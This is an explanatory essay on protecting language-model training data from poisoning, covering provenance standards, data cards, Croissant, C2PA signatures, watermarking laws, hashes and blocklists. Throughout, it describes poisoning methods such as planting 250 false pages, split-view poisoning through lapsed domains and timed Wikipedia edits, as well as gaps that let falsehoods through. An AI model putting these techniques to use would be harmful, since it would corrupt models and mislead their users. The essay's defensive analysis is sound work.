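Some proposals respond to the risk of tampering with training data. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley, who works on public policy at the University of Southampton, calls for a British national framework to secure data provenance. Sackley argues that no British standard or certificate defines a trusted training dataset. Different public bodies handle AI safety, cybersecurity and data infrastructure, and none is responsible for keeping training data intact.

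The gap is real, but Sackley draws too much from the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, which produced only gibberish. Sackley also wants a framework that can prove data is "clean, verified, and auditable", but each of these properties needs a different kind of evidence. A certifier could record a dataset's hash so that developers could later confirm that nobody had changed the data. This would catch split-view poisoning, in which the content at an address changes later. It would not catch the false comment about the dam if the comment was already in the dataset when the certifier recorded the hash.

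In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024), Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur offer a more detailed plan. They focus mainly on models that could help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but they also list poisoning among the problems that data regulation should address. They describe about fifteen measures and concentrate on five they consider underexplored.

One of the five is mandatory filtering. Government safety agencies would decide what counts as unsafe content, developers would use language models to remove it before training, and auditors would check that the filters worked. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the filtering to remove poisoning attacks too, so this proposal is therefore aimed at the catch test. They describe more briefly another idea aimed at the same test, in which volunteers would label pieces of data as safe or unsafe to train an automatic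 classifier.

Filtering would probably work better on dangerous instructions than on false statements, because a language model can identify a recipe for a weapon from the text alone but not whether a particular dam passed its inspection. A government that extended the criteria to false content would also be deciding which disputed claims developers may use. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with racist material, which a model may need in its training data to detect racism. Similarly, fact-checks repeat the false claims they correct, so a crude filter would remove both, although the research reported by NPR found that fact-checks in the training data helped models answer correctly.

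Another measure would have authors mark dangerous documents with unique codes, called canary tokens, and register the codes with a regulator. Developers would have to search their training data for the codes and remove any documents that contain them. This could keep experimental pages, like those that Guerra and colleagues published, out of the training data for future models. It would not protect against attackers, who would not label their own false documents.

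Hausenloy and colleagues also propose "know your customer" rules for companies that sell data, modelled on banks' identity checks. Sellers would verify who was buying certain datasets and tell the government. This could help keep dangerous data from the wrong buyers, but it would not protect an honest buyer from a poisoned dataset. For that, the developer would need to establish who compiled the dataset, where they got it and whether anyone could have changed it.

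Their reporting proposal comes closer to this. Above a size threshold, developers and data sellers would have to disclose their datasets for pretraining and later stages to a government auditor. They would report sources, composition, filtering techniques and any important changes through a secure system. In Shen and colleagues' terms, the auditor would have full access, which neither the AI Act's summary nor AB 2013 gives anyone.

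With the text and its source records, an auditor could search for the claim about the dam, find the newspaper's page and open the archived copy. This would pass the trace test, provided the reports linked each document to its source. It could pass the catch test only if developers reported before training, and even then the auditor would need a reason to search billions of documents for a claim about one dam.

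Hausenloy and colleagues accept that governments would need much more technical expertise to evaluate so much data. They also discuss requiring companies that scrape the web to record their sources in a standard form, so that people can trace unsafe content to its origin. Common Crawl already does this, so the rule would change little for much of the web. The rule would help with injected falsehoods only if it also covered extraction, deduplication and mixing, where developers lose most of the information about sources.

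## Datasheets, data cards and dataset provenance standards

Researchers designed standard documentation for datasets years before the EU or California required developers to publish anything about their training data. The people who build a dataset usually write its documentation and distribute the two together. A developer choosing between datasets can therefore read the documentation before training a model, whereas an EU public summary may appear only after the model has been trained.

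### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components supply even the simplest part with a datasheet that lists its characteristics and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for the data used to train AI. The dataset's creators answer more than fifty questions in seven groups:

| Group | Typical questions, shortened |
|---|---|
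| Motivation | Who created the dataset, why, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | What does it contain, and does it have known errors or duplicates? |
| Collection | Who collected the data, how, and over what period? |
| Processing | What did the creators remove or change, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | Which tasks is the dataset unsuitable for? |
| Distribution | Who will receive it, and under what licence? |
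| Maintenance | Who will correct errors, and will old versions remain available? |

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group of questions at the stage it covers. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also oppose automating the answers, because they want creators to think about what they are doing while they can still change it.

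Some datasheet questions bear directly on data poisoning. Creators have to explain whether the dataset depends on outside material, such as web pages, and whether anyone guarantees that this material will stay the same. An honest answer for LAION-400M, which was a list of web addresses, would have revealed the weakness that split-view poisoning exploits. Creators also explain whether outsiders can add to the dataset and whether anyone checks the additions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already cover some of what matters for security and need only a few more questions.

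Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not intended to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. Datasheets are also slow to write. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) includes full datasheets for only three popular datasets and uses a shorter format for the rest, because writing full datasheets for all of them would have taken too much work.

### Data cards

A data card is shorter than a datasheet and has a more regular layout. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a template they developed over two years with 12 teams at a large technology company, producing 22 cards. The template covers 31 themes, including the data's original sources, the filtering criteria, how the creators validated the data and the differences between versions.

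For each theme, the creators answer questions at three levels of detail. In a card for web text, the first question might be whether the dataset includes news sites, the second which ones, and the third why the creators considered them reliable. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the most detailed questions were the hardest to answer but the most useful for judging risk.

Data cards are written for people who use or review datasets, but these readers may not know how to interpret what a card reports. In one case, the creators of an image dataset reported that nearly 40% of its age labels were "unknown", and the reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable without discussing it with the creators. Similarly, if a card for web text reported that 2% of the pages came from websites less than a year old, a reader would need to know the usual figure before treating this as a warning.

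### Croissant

Datasheets and data cards consist largely of prose, which is hard for software to use. Croissant is a format for dataset descriptions that programs can read. MLCommons, a consortium that develops standards and tests for machine learning, published version 1.1 of the format on 29 January 2026.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every dataset description to include the dataset's name, web address, licence, creators, publication date, a short summary and a list of its files. MLCommons also recommends including a version number, the languages and the date of the last change.

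Version 1.1 of Croissant added a standard way to record provenance. Creators can state what their data came from, which process produced it, and which person, organisation or program was responsible. They can attach this information to the whole dataset, one file, one column of a table or a single value. One example in the specification attributes a file to Common Crawl and gives the time the crawl ended. Croissant can therefore hold a source record for every page in a dataset, but the provenance fields are optional.

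Hashes are optional too, although MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with numbered versions. Each hash covers a whole file, which may contain thousands of web pages, so a mismatch shows that something changed but not which page. MLCommons advises creators to omit the hash for any file they are still updating, because each update would cause an error. If an attacker altered one of those files, users would have no hash to detect the change. Users may also overlook invalid hashes. Two of the hashes in the specification's opening example have 32 characters, although the type of hash named there has 64.

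About 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions, according to MLCommons' *Croissant 1.1 Standard* (2026). The large repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML include them, and Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. But a repository can generate a basic description from an existing data card, so the total doesn't show how many creators have recorded any provenance.

### The Data & Trust Alliance's standards

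The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, developed its Data Provenance Standards with IBM and 18 other firms. Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, lists the eight areas they cover:

- source
- lineage, meaning what has happened to the data since its creation
- legal rights
- privacy and protection
- recency
- data type
- intended use
- restrictions

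The basic entries include a unique identifier for the dataset, its issuer, the date and method of its creation, and where companies process and store it.

OASIS, which publishes open technical standards, is turning these into a formal specification. It released the first draft of version 1.0 in May 2026 and took comments until 12 June, according to its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). It does not appear to have approved a final version by early December.

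The original standards described each dataset as a whole, according to CMS Critic's *Can You Trust Your AI Data*. OASIS's *Call for Participation* aims for more detail, down to single columns of a table. This suits business records, where a column might contain phone numbers from a particular supplier. In a web dataset, one column usually holds the text of every page, so a planted page would have the same provenance label as all the others.

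Evidence of the standards' benefits comes mainly from IBM, which helped write them. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that the standards helped IBM's staff review new datasets faster, but it gives no figures. IBM also changed its technology and procedures during the same period.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company can quickly check whether its software contains one with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. If a public dataset turned out to be poisoned, developers with such lists could find out within minutes which of their models were trained on it.

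Two existing software standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX added a dataset section in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that this section records a dataset's origins, suppliers, collection process, size, preprocessing, intended use and known biases.

On 12 May 2026, the G7 countries issued guidelines on the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials (G7, 2026). One of their seven parts covers datasets (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). The required information includes hashes, licences, and the provenance and sensitivity of datasets (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The French cybersecurity agency expects the guidelines to change as AI develops (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*,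 2026).

Few developers produce these lists so far. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, the work of keeping the lists up to date, and competing formats that don't always work together. In a survey it cites, only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software.

### Missing and wrong entries

Dataset creators often fill in these documents badly. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams tended to copy the finished card of a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template. This saved time but produced identical, inaccurate answers, and any error in the first card spread to the copies. Some teams wrote "N/A" when they were unsure.

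The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre, checked the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning in its first audit, in 2023. The group traced the datasets to their original creators and compared the licences it found with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%.

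The audit's results are discouraging for tracing false content, although it did not examine such content directly. Users have a strong reason to check licence entries, because a wrong licence can lead to a lawsuit. They have less reason to check entries about which filter a creator used, so those are unlikely to be more accurate than the licence entries.

### A data card for a poisoned dataset

An accurate card can also be useless to an investigator. Suppose a university lab builds a dataset called Meadow from Common Crawl's November 2025 snapshot. It contains 100 million English web pages, and an attacker planted 250 of them. The planted pages are spread across 40 new websites and claim, each in different words, that the dam failed its safety inspection. The lab knows nothing about this and completes its card honestly:

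| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and creator | Meadow 1.0, by a university lab |
| Purpose | Pretraining language models |
| Source | Common Crawl |
| Size | 100 million web pages, 80 billion tokens |
| Date of collection | November 2025 |
| Processing | Extracted the text, filtered by language, length and quality, removed near-copies |
| Validation | Staff read 1,000 random pages and found nothing unusual |
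| Known errors | Some pages may contain inaccurate statements |
| Licence | Common Crawl's terms of use |
| Unsuitable uses | Medical or legal advice |

Every entry is correct, and all of them would be the same if the attacker had never planted anything. The validation entry sounds the most reassuring, but the expected number of planted pages in the sample is tiny:

1,000 × 250 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0025

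The staff therefore had about a 1 in 400 chance of reading even one, and it would have looked like ordinary local news. The entry about inaccurate statements would apply to any large web dataset, so it gives a developer no reason to avoid this one.

Real cards can include somewhat more detail. Hugging Face's *Creative Commons Common Crawl*, the card for a dataset built from 52 Common Crawl snapshots, names the software that its creators used to extract the text. This describes how they processed the collection, but an investigator also needs to know what happened to a particular page. These extra fields would help:

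| Extra field | Entry for Meadow | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | CC-MAIN-2025-47 | Search one snapshot instead of more than a hundred |
| Address list | Address and capture time of every page | Find the archived pages and see which sites they came from |
| Hashes | One for each original page and one for its extracted text | Confirm that a page or its text is the version the lab used |
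| Filter versions | Extractor version, blocklist date and quality threshold | Rerun the filters and see why a page passed |
| Removal log | Address and capture time of every deleted near-copy | Find earlier copies and see how far the text had spread |

Suppose a resident reads in the output of a model trained on Meadow that the dam failed its inspection. An investigator who searches Meadow for the dam's name might find 260 pages. The address list would show that 250 of them are on 40 unfamiliar websites, and domain registration records might show that all 40 were registered in the same month. The investigator could also use Common Crawl's index of the snapshot to find the original pages and check them against the hashes. Other developers who used the November snapshot could then look for the same 40 sites in their own data.

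The address list is the most valuable addition because it connects the text to its sources. Adding the snapshot identifier takes the least work, since the lab has to write it only once.

Even with all these fields, Meadow's card would pass only the trace test. The extra records could help a developer catch the pages before training, but only if the developer examined the records for suspicious patterns. A developer who just checked that the card was complete would still train on all 250 pages.

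### How records decay

Even a complete card describes a dataset only as it was when the creators wrote the card. Other developers may later merge it with other datasets, filter it or have a model rewrite it.

If a company merges Meadow with thirty other datasets and its card lists Meadow only by name, an investigator has to find the lab's records for the right version, which may no longer be online. These chains can be long. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the public ancestry of 15 model families by hand and found 2,778 connections between datasets, models, websites and other sources. Some sources were nine steps away from the finished model. The map for Olmo 3 alone has 1,357 connections.

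Small losses add up over a long chain. If a page passed through nine datasets, and each creator kept 90% of the source records they received, the chance that its record survived would be:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

This is an extreme case, because many of the connections Hong and colleagues mapped involve models rather than copied text, and most pages pass through fewer datasets. In work presented in 2025, the Data Provenance Initiative extended its audit to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets and found that licence information had been lost in practice. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content they were built from came with restrictions on commercial use. Someone who read only the final dataset's licence would often have missed the conditions on its sources.

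Filtering can make an accurate card misleading. Suppose an engineering company selects the 50,000 pages in Meadow that discuss dams, including 200 of the planted pages. The planted share rises from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 250. If the company copies the lab's card, readers will still learn that staff checked 1,000 random pages and found nothing unusual. But nobody has sampled the smaller dataset, where 1,000 random pages would contain about four planted ones.

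Rewriting causes more damage, because the address stays the same while the words change. Graf and colleagues found that most plain claims survive rewriting, but Meadow's hashes would no longer match the text. To keep the text linked to its source, a developer would have to record the original page, the rewriting model, its instructions and a hash of the new text. If the model combined several pages, the record would need to list them all, and still might not show which one supplied a given claim.

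A model can also add falsehoods that were in none of the original pages. Hong and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on made-up statements from Claude 3, which the newer model then repeated. To trace those errors, Anthropic would have needed a record of which model wrote each document, not just a list of web addresses.

### One standard or several

Longpre and colleagues argue for a single standard covering a dataset's origin, authenticity, licence and consent, because existing tools each handle part of the problem and do not work well together. IBM's experience supports this argument. Its staff sometimes have to check datasets by hand, even when the provenance information is complete, because suppliers use different terms and definitions.

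Several of the researchers who designed these documents doubt that one form can suit every dataset. Gebru and colleagues expect creators to write datasheets only if the questions fit their existing tools and procedures. Hong and colleagues prefer a flexible framework to "rigidly constrained standards", partly because tracing every source takes so much work. Pushkarna and colleagues started with a single template but found it could not describe every dataset well. When teams deleted or reworded questions, however, their cards became hard to compare.

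The objections are strongest for questions that require judgement. A collection of medical scans and a web dataset can cause very different harms, so it makes sense to ask their creators different questions. But every captured web page has an address, a capture time and a hash. A short compulsory list of these facts, along with the parent dataset and the software versions, would leave creators free to write the rest as they liked. Software would have to compile the list, because nobody can write 100 million source records by hand. Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation would still apply to the questions meant to make creators think.

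Croissant is the obvious place for such a list, since it can already record most of these facts and the large repositories use it. Developers would still need a reason to fill it in. Longpre and colleagues note that companies can increase their risk of lawsuits by disclosing their data, and suggest that the authorities could offer legal protection to companies that do.

Someone who uploads a poisoned dataset can give it a complete Croissant description with correct hashes, and software that checks the description will find nothing wrong, so a developer would still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

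## Content Credentials: signed records of where a file came from

People who compile datasets usually have to document files that somebody else made. With Content Credentials, a camera or program records where a photograph, video or document came from, signs the record and attaches it to the file. Anyone who later receives the file can check whether it or its record has changed.

The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of one project by Adobe and another by the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA published the first version in December 2021. Version 2.3, dated January 2026, added support for plain text, and C2PA has since released version 2.4.

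### How a file gets its record

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of the dam with a camera that supports the standard. In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) describes what the camera does:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. They might include the camera's model, the time and place, and a thumbnail of the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it as another assertion. This is called a hard binding, because it ties the record to one particular file.
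3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. A certificate from an outside authority identifies the signer.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds this in the image file. "Content Credential" is the everyday name for a manifest.

The certificates are of an established type, X.509, because C2PA (2025) preferred existing technology to new inventions.

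At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture. This changes its hash, so the camera's manifest no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard creates a second manifest, with a new hash and its own signature, and keeps the camera's manifest. The second manifest lists the crop as an action and the original photograph as an ingredient. Each later edit can add another manifest. The software may also delete an assertion from an earlier manifest, such as the location, but it has to record the deletion, and it must not delete the list of edits or the hash.

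A program called a validator checks all this. It confirms that the signature matches the claim, recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list, such as the default list C2PA maintains. A signature can also come with a time-stamp from a separate authority, which shows that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing, so a validator can still accept the signature after the certificate expires.

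### What a valid signature proves

The specifications make only two security claims, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical analysis of the standard. A validator can detect tampering with the record and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. Neither claim is about whether the content is true, and C2PA's principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". If the newspaper signs an article that wrongly states that the dam failed its inspection, the signature is still valid.

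The hash may not cover the whole file. Since version 2.2, signers have been able to exclude the file's ordinary metadata, where photographers often store captions and dates. Someone could then rewrite the caption without invalidating the signature. Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, many of which come from the surrounding web page, which the photograph's signature does not cover. A genuine, correctly signed photograph of the dam could therefore teach a model a falsehood if the page described it as the dam that failed its inspection.

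A signature also may not identify a person. In version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA removed the fields that named people and introduced a trust list meant for certificates issued to hardware and software. Someone investigating a doctored picture of the dam might learn only which editing program signed it. Slides from C2PA (2024) list an identity extension, which a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, maintains.

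Content Credentials can also be forged. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image that passed validation as an unedited photograph from a phone's camera.

### Records for text

The claim about the dam is text, which is harder to sign than a photograph because people can copy the words without copying a file. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation for a company's signing software, describes three methods in version 2.4. A web publisher can put the record, or a link to it, in the page's code. A programmer can put it in a comment or header of a program or another structured file. For plain text, software converts the record into invisible characters and adds them to the end of the text.

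The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can display. Unicode includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so one selector can represent each byte of the record. Adding a 5,000-byte record to a 200-character comment would make the comment 26 times as long without changing how it looks on screen.

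In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this breaks the rules for using variation selectors. They add that the committee generally considers invisible characters a poor way to carry metadata because such characters can interfere with text processing, although C2PA's design is unlikely to disrupt searching.

According to Encypher, the invisible characters remain when someone copies and pastes the text. An article copied to other websites might therefore keep its original record, which could help with tracing. But anyone who wants to hide where a text came from can delete the characters with a line of code or retype the text.

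### Permission to train

Early versions of the standard included an assertion about training and data mining, in which the signer stated whether others could use the file to train AI. C2PA removed the assertion in version 2.0, and the Creator Assertions Working Group now maintains it as an extension.

A developer who obeys this field learns whether the signer consents to training, which is useful for copyright but irrelevant to accuracy. Obeying it could even make a training set slightly worse, because a newspaper that sells access to its archive has a reason to forbid free training, while someone who plants false claims for models to learn will always allow it.

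### Recovering a lost record

A manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without one, and so can software that re-encodes an image to make it smaller. C2PA's remedy is a soft binding, which connects the picture itself to a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere. There are two types:

- **A watermark** is a faint pattern that software adds to the picture. People cannot see it, but a program can read an identifier from it.
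- **A fingerprint** is a short description that software computes from the picture's existing features. Near-identical pictures have matching fingerprints, so the software does not need to change the picture.

The signer stores the manifest in an online database called a manifest repository. If someone later finds a copy of the dam photograph without its manifest, a program can read the watermark or compute the fingerprint and use it to look up the manifest. C2PA's implementation guidance also suggests using these repositories for formats that cannot contain a manifest.

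The recovered manifest describes the original file, so its hash will not match a resized copy. A person can compare the copy with the thumbnail in the manifest, but software cannot confirm that the two are the same in every detail. If someone had painted a crack onto the dam, the altered picture might still match the original's fingerprint and lead to a genuine manifest.

### Adoption and stripping

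C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with built-in support, and Adobe has added the feature to its creative software. Meta and OpenAI have said they will attach C2PA data to images their models generate, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

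The figure of 6,000 counts organisations, not files, so it does not show what share of the web's pictures or pages carry a signature. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a related October study by Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection. Its software identified 3,379 files from Facebook and Instagram adverts as containing AI-generated media, and two of them (0.06%) disclosed this. The study relied on the company's own detector and measured disclosure to viewers, not the presence of C2PA records, but it suggests that few advertisers volunteer this kind of information.

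Even files that start with a record often lose it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" as causes, though "most" is a judgement rather than a measured rate. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) says more cautiously that platforms which re-encode uploads may not preserve the data. Ordinary websites have a similar problem with simpler records. In *Drupal Image Attribution and Content Credentials*, van Loon and Jason (2026) describe photographs on Dutch heritage sites that had the creator's name on the page but lost it when someone downloaded the file.

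### From the web page to the training set

Suppose the newspaper publishes the signed photograph with its article about the dam, and a reader adds the false comment below. The two usually reach a training set by different routes:

| Stage | Signed photograph | Unsigned comment |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The website may make a smaller copy and drop the record | The comment becomes part of the page |
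| Crawling | Common Crawl stores the photograph's address within the page, but usually not the image file | Common Crawl stores the comment with the rest of the page |
| Extraction | The developer downloads the image, with its record if the website kept it | The software keeps the comment's words and discards the page's code |
| Filtering | The developer resizes the image, which normally removes the record | The filters check form and quality, not signatures |
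| Training | The model learns from the pixels and a caption | The model learns from the words |

The photograph's signature is therefore most likely to be intact just after the download. A developer who wanted to use it would have to validate it then and save the result, including the signer and date, in the image's source record. After resizing, the developer could recover the signature only through a soft binding.

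The comment was never signed, and the filters do not penalize it for that. The newspaper could sign the whole page using the method for web pages. Common Crawl's archived copy would then keep the signature, although extraction would remove it from the training text. But if the comments are part of the page's code, the signature would cover them too. The false claim about the dam would then have a valid signature from a respectable publisher, and the newspaper would have to sign the page again whenever a reader added a comment.

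Invisible characters are more likely to survive extraction because they are part of the text. However, filters that discard pages with too many symbols could reject a text because of its signature. If extraction removed even a heading from a signed article, the hash would also no longer match.

### Training only on signed content

A developer could try to keep out planted text by training only on signed content, but this would leave very little data for a text model. The method for signing plain text dates from the end of 2025, after every Common Crawl snapshot used for Olmo 3. Publishers could sign their old pages now, but the timestamps would show when they signed the pages, not when they wrote them.

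The web of 2026 would not supply much more. Suppose that each of C2PA's 6,000 members and affiliates had one website and signed everything on it. Compared with the 33.1 million registered domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, that would be:

6,000 ÷ 33,100,000 ≈ 0.00018, or 0.018%

This is only a rough guide, because some members run platforms with billions of files, while others make cameras or software and publish little themselves. But the share would have to be hundreds of times larger before a developer could build a large text model from it.

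The rule would exclude almost everyone who publishes with ordinary tools, including bloggers, forum users and small local newspapers. It would also exclude people with good reasons to avoid signing. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and prompted her for her name, email address and country during installation, so the footage could reveal who she is.

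*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) identifies a related problem for platforms that look for signed labels on AI content. Because people can remove the metadata, a platform would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious. That is reasonable only if everyone signs everything, including material made without any use of AI.

Propagandists could sign too. Software that supports the standard will sign a false article as readily as a true one, and a state broadcaster can obtain a certificate like any other company. They would also have a stronger motive than most. Suppose that a million pages discuss some subject and a propaganda network wrote 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. If the network signs all its pages and 1% of the other authors sign theirs, the signed collection contains 1,000 propaganda pages and 9,990 others:

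1,000 ÷ 10,990 ≈ 9.1%

The rule would have made propaganda about 91 times as common in the training data.

A stricter version would accept signatures only from publishers the developer already trusts. This would make impersonation much harder, because a website that imitates a newspaper cannot produce the newspaper's signature. The developer could also recognise the newspaper's articles on other sites, if the copies kept their signatures. But the protection would come mainly from the developer's choice of publishers. A trusted publisher can still be wrong, or sign a page that contains a false comment.

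### Laws on marking AI output

Several laws now promote signed records and watermarks for AI output, but not for the data developers collect for training. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest.

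These duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and carry the same maximum fines as the duty to publish a training summary. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, describes how to comply. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the code generally requires several layers of marking, including signed metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single technique is good enough.

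The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, considers it the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Companies that sign the code must also let the public check for their marks. By 2 February 2027, they must make it possible to find the right detector without trying each company's in turn.

Under the code, companies must try to preserve metadata marks when their systems transform a marked file into new output. That commitment does not appear to cover collecting training data, so a developer could still discard every mark while building a dataset. The code only encourages online platforms to preserve marks on the files people upload.

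For text, watermarks are likely to matter more than metadata. Anthropic has committed to watermarking all text from Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026, wherever people use them (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). The watermark is a secret statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. It remains after copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*). Google's SynthID system also covers text, and Google has been working on it with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

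A developer could use these marks to find synthetic text on the web before training. This might help catch a campaign that used a commercial chatbot to write thousands of articles, and it would reduce the risk of passing one model's mistakes on to the next. But a detector that handled 1,000 documents a second would need about 112 days to check the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's pool, and the developer would have to repeat the check for each company's watermark. If a company published its detection method, developers could run the check much faster on their own machines.

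The results would still be a poor guide to what is false. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also appears in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. A developer who removed all watermarked pages would lose accurate work by people who use AI to correct their English, a group that Masnick also worries about. Propagandists could avoid the watermark by writing the text themselves or using a model that does not add one. The articles that the Pravda network republishes would carry a watermark only if an AI system had written, translated or edited them. The comment about the dam is short and factual, so the watermark might not work even if a chatbot had written it.

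California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, has applied since August 2026 to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer a free tool that detects it. A 2025 amendment goes further than the EU's code on removing provenance data. From January 2027, it forbids large online platforms to knowingly remove such data if it follows a widely adopted standard and keeping it is technically feasible. More signed photographs might then reach developers with their records intact. The hidden disclosure requirement does not cover text, so a chatbot's false comment about the dam would need no mark under California law.

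## Using source records to catch false content before training

Few web pages carry signatures, and a developer's software usually discards those that exist. The developer can still keep its own source record for every page it collects. To catch an injected falsehood before training, it also needs a rule for deciding from those records which pages to keep.

### Detecting changed files

For a hash check, a dataset's creators record a hash for each file they list. The developer downloads a file, computes its hash again and keeps the file only if the two hashes match. This stops split-view poisoning, because an attacker who takes over a lapsed domain cannot produce a different file with the same hash.

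Rejecting every file whose hash has changed throws away a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, with the images at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. This check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although many websites had probably just resized or re-encoded their pictures. A perceptual hash, which barely changes when someone resizes an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker could adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matched too.

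Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Two datasets already included hashes before Carlini and colleagues published their attack. For each dataset, the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download programs verified the hashes.

Developers can also use hashes to seal text they have already stored. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the two Metis-1.6 models, describes a sealed training set of 805 billion tokens, divided into 806 hashed files. These hashes would reveal later tampering, but not a false comment that was already in the files when the developers sealed them.

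An ordinary web page has no trusted original to compare it with. Its owner may rewrite it completely for good reasons, so a developer can't tell from a changed hash whether the new text is true.

Dates can help catch false content that hashes miss, if someone is correcting the source. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They proposed that Wikipedia delay each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators undo in time from 50% to 90%. A developer could similarly revisit the dam article before training and drop the comment if the newspaper had deleted it, though waiting would not help if nobody at the newspaper reads the comments.

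### Judging the website

A blocklist takes so little computation that developers can apply it to billions of pages, and it works on websites that publish little except propaganda, such as those in the Pravda network. It misses the same text when another site carries it, as happened with most of the Chinese state material in Waight and colleagues' study.

A developer could strengthen the blocklist by using the text of blocked pages as well as their addresses. Deduplication software already finds groups of near-identical pages, so running it before deleting the blocked pages could show which other sites carried the same text. But deleting every page in a group would remove genuine news articles that propaganda sites had copied. The method would also miss translations and thorough rewrites.

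Ratings allow finer decisions than a blocklist, since a developer could use more text from highly rated sites and less from the rest. But someone has to produce the ratings, and people disagree about them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models treat news brands, relies on ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and describes them as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. No rating service could cover most of the millions of websites in a single Common Crawl release. If the developer gives unrated sites a low score, it loses most small websites. If it gives them a neutral score, an attacker can avoid a bad rating by registering a new domain.

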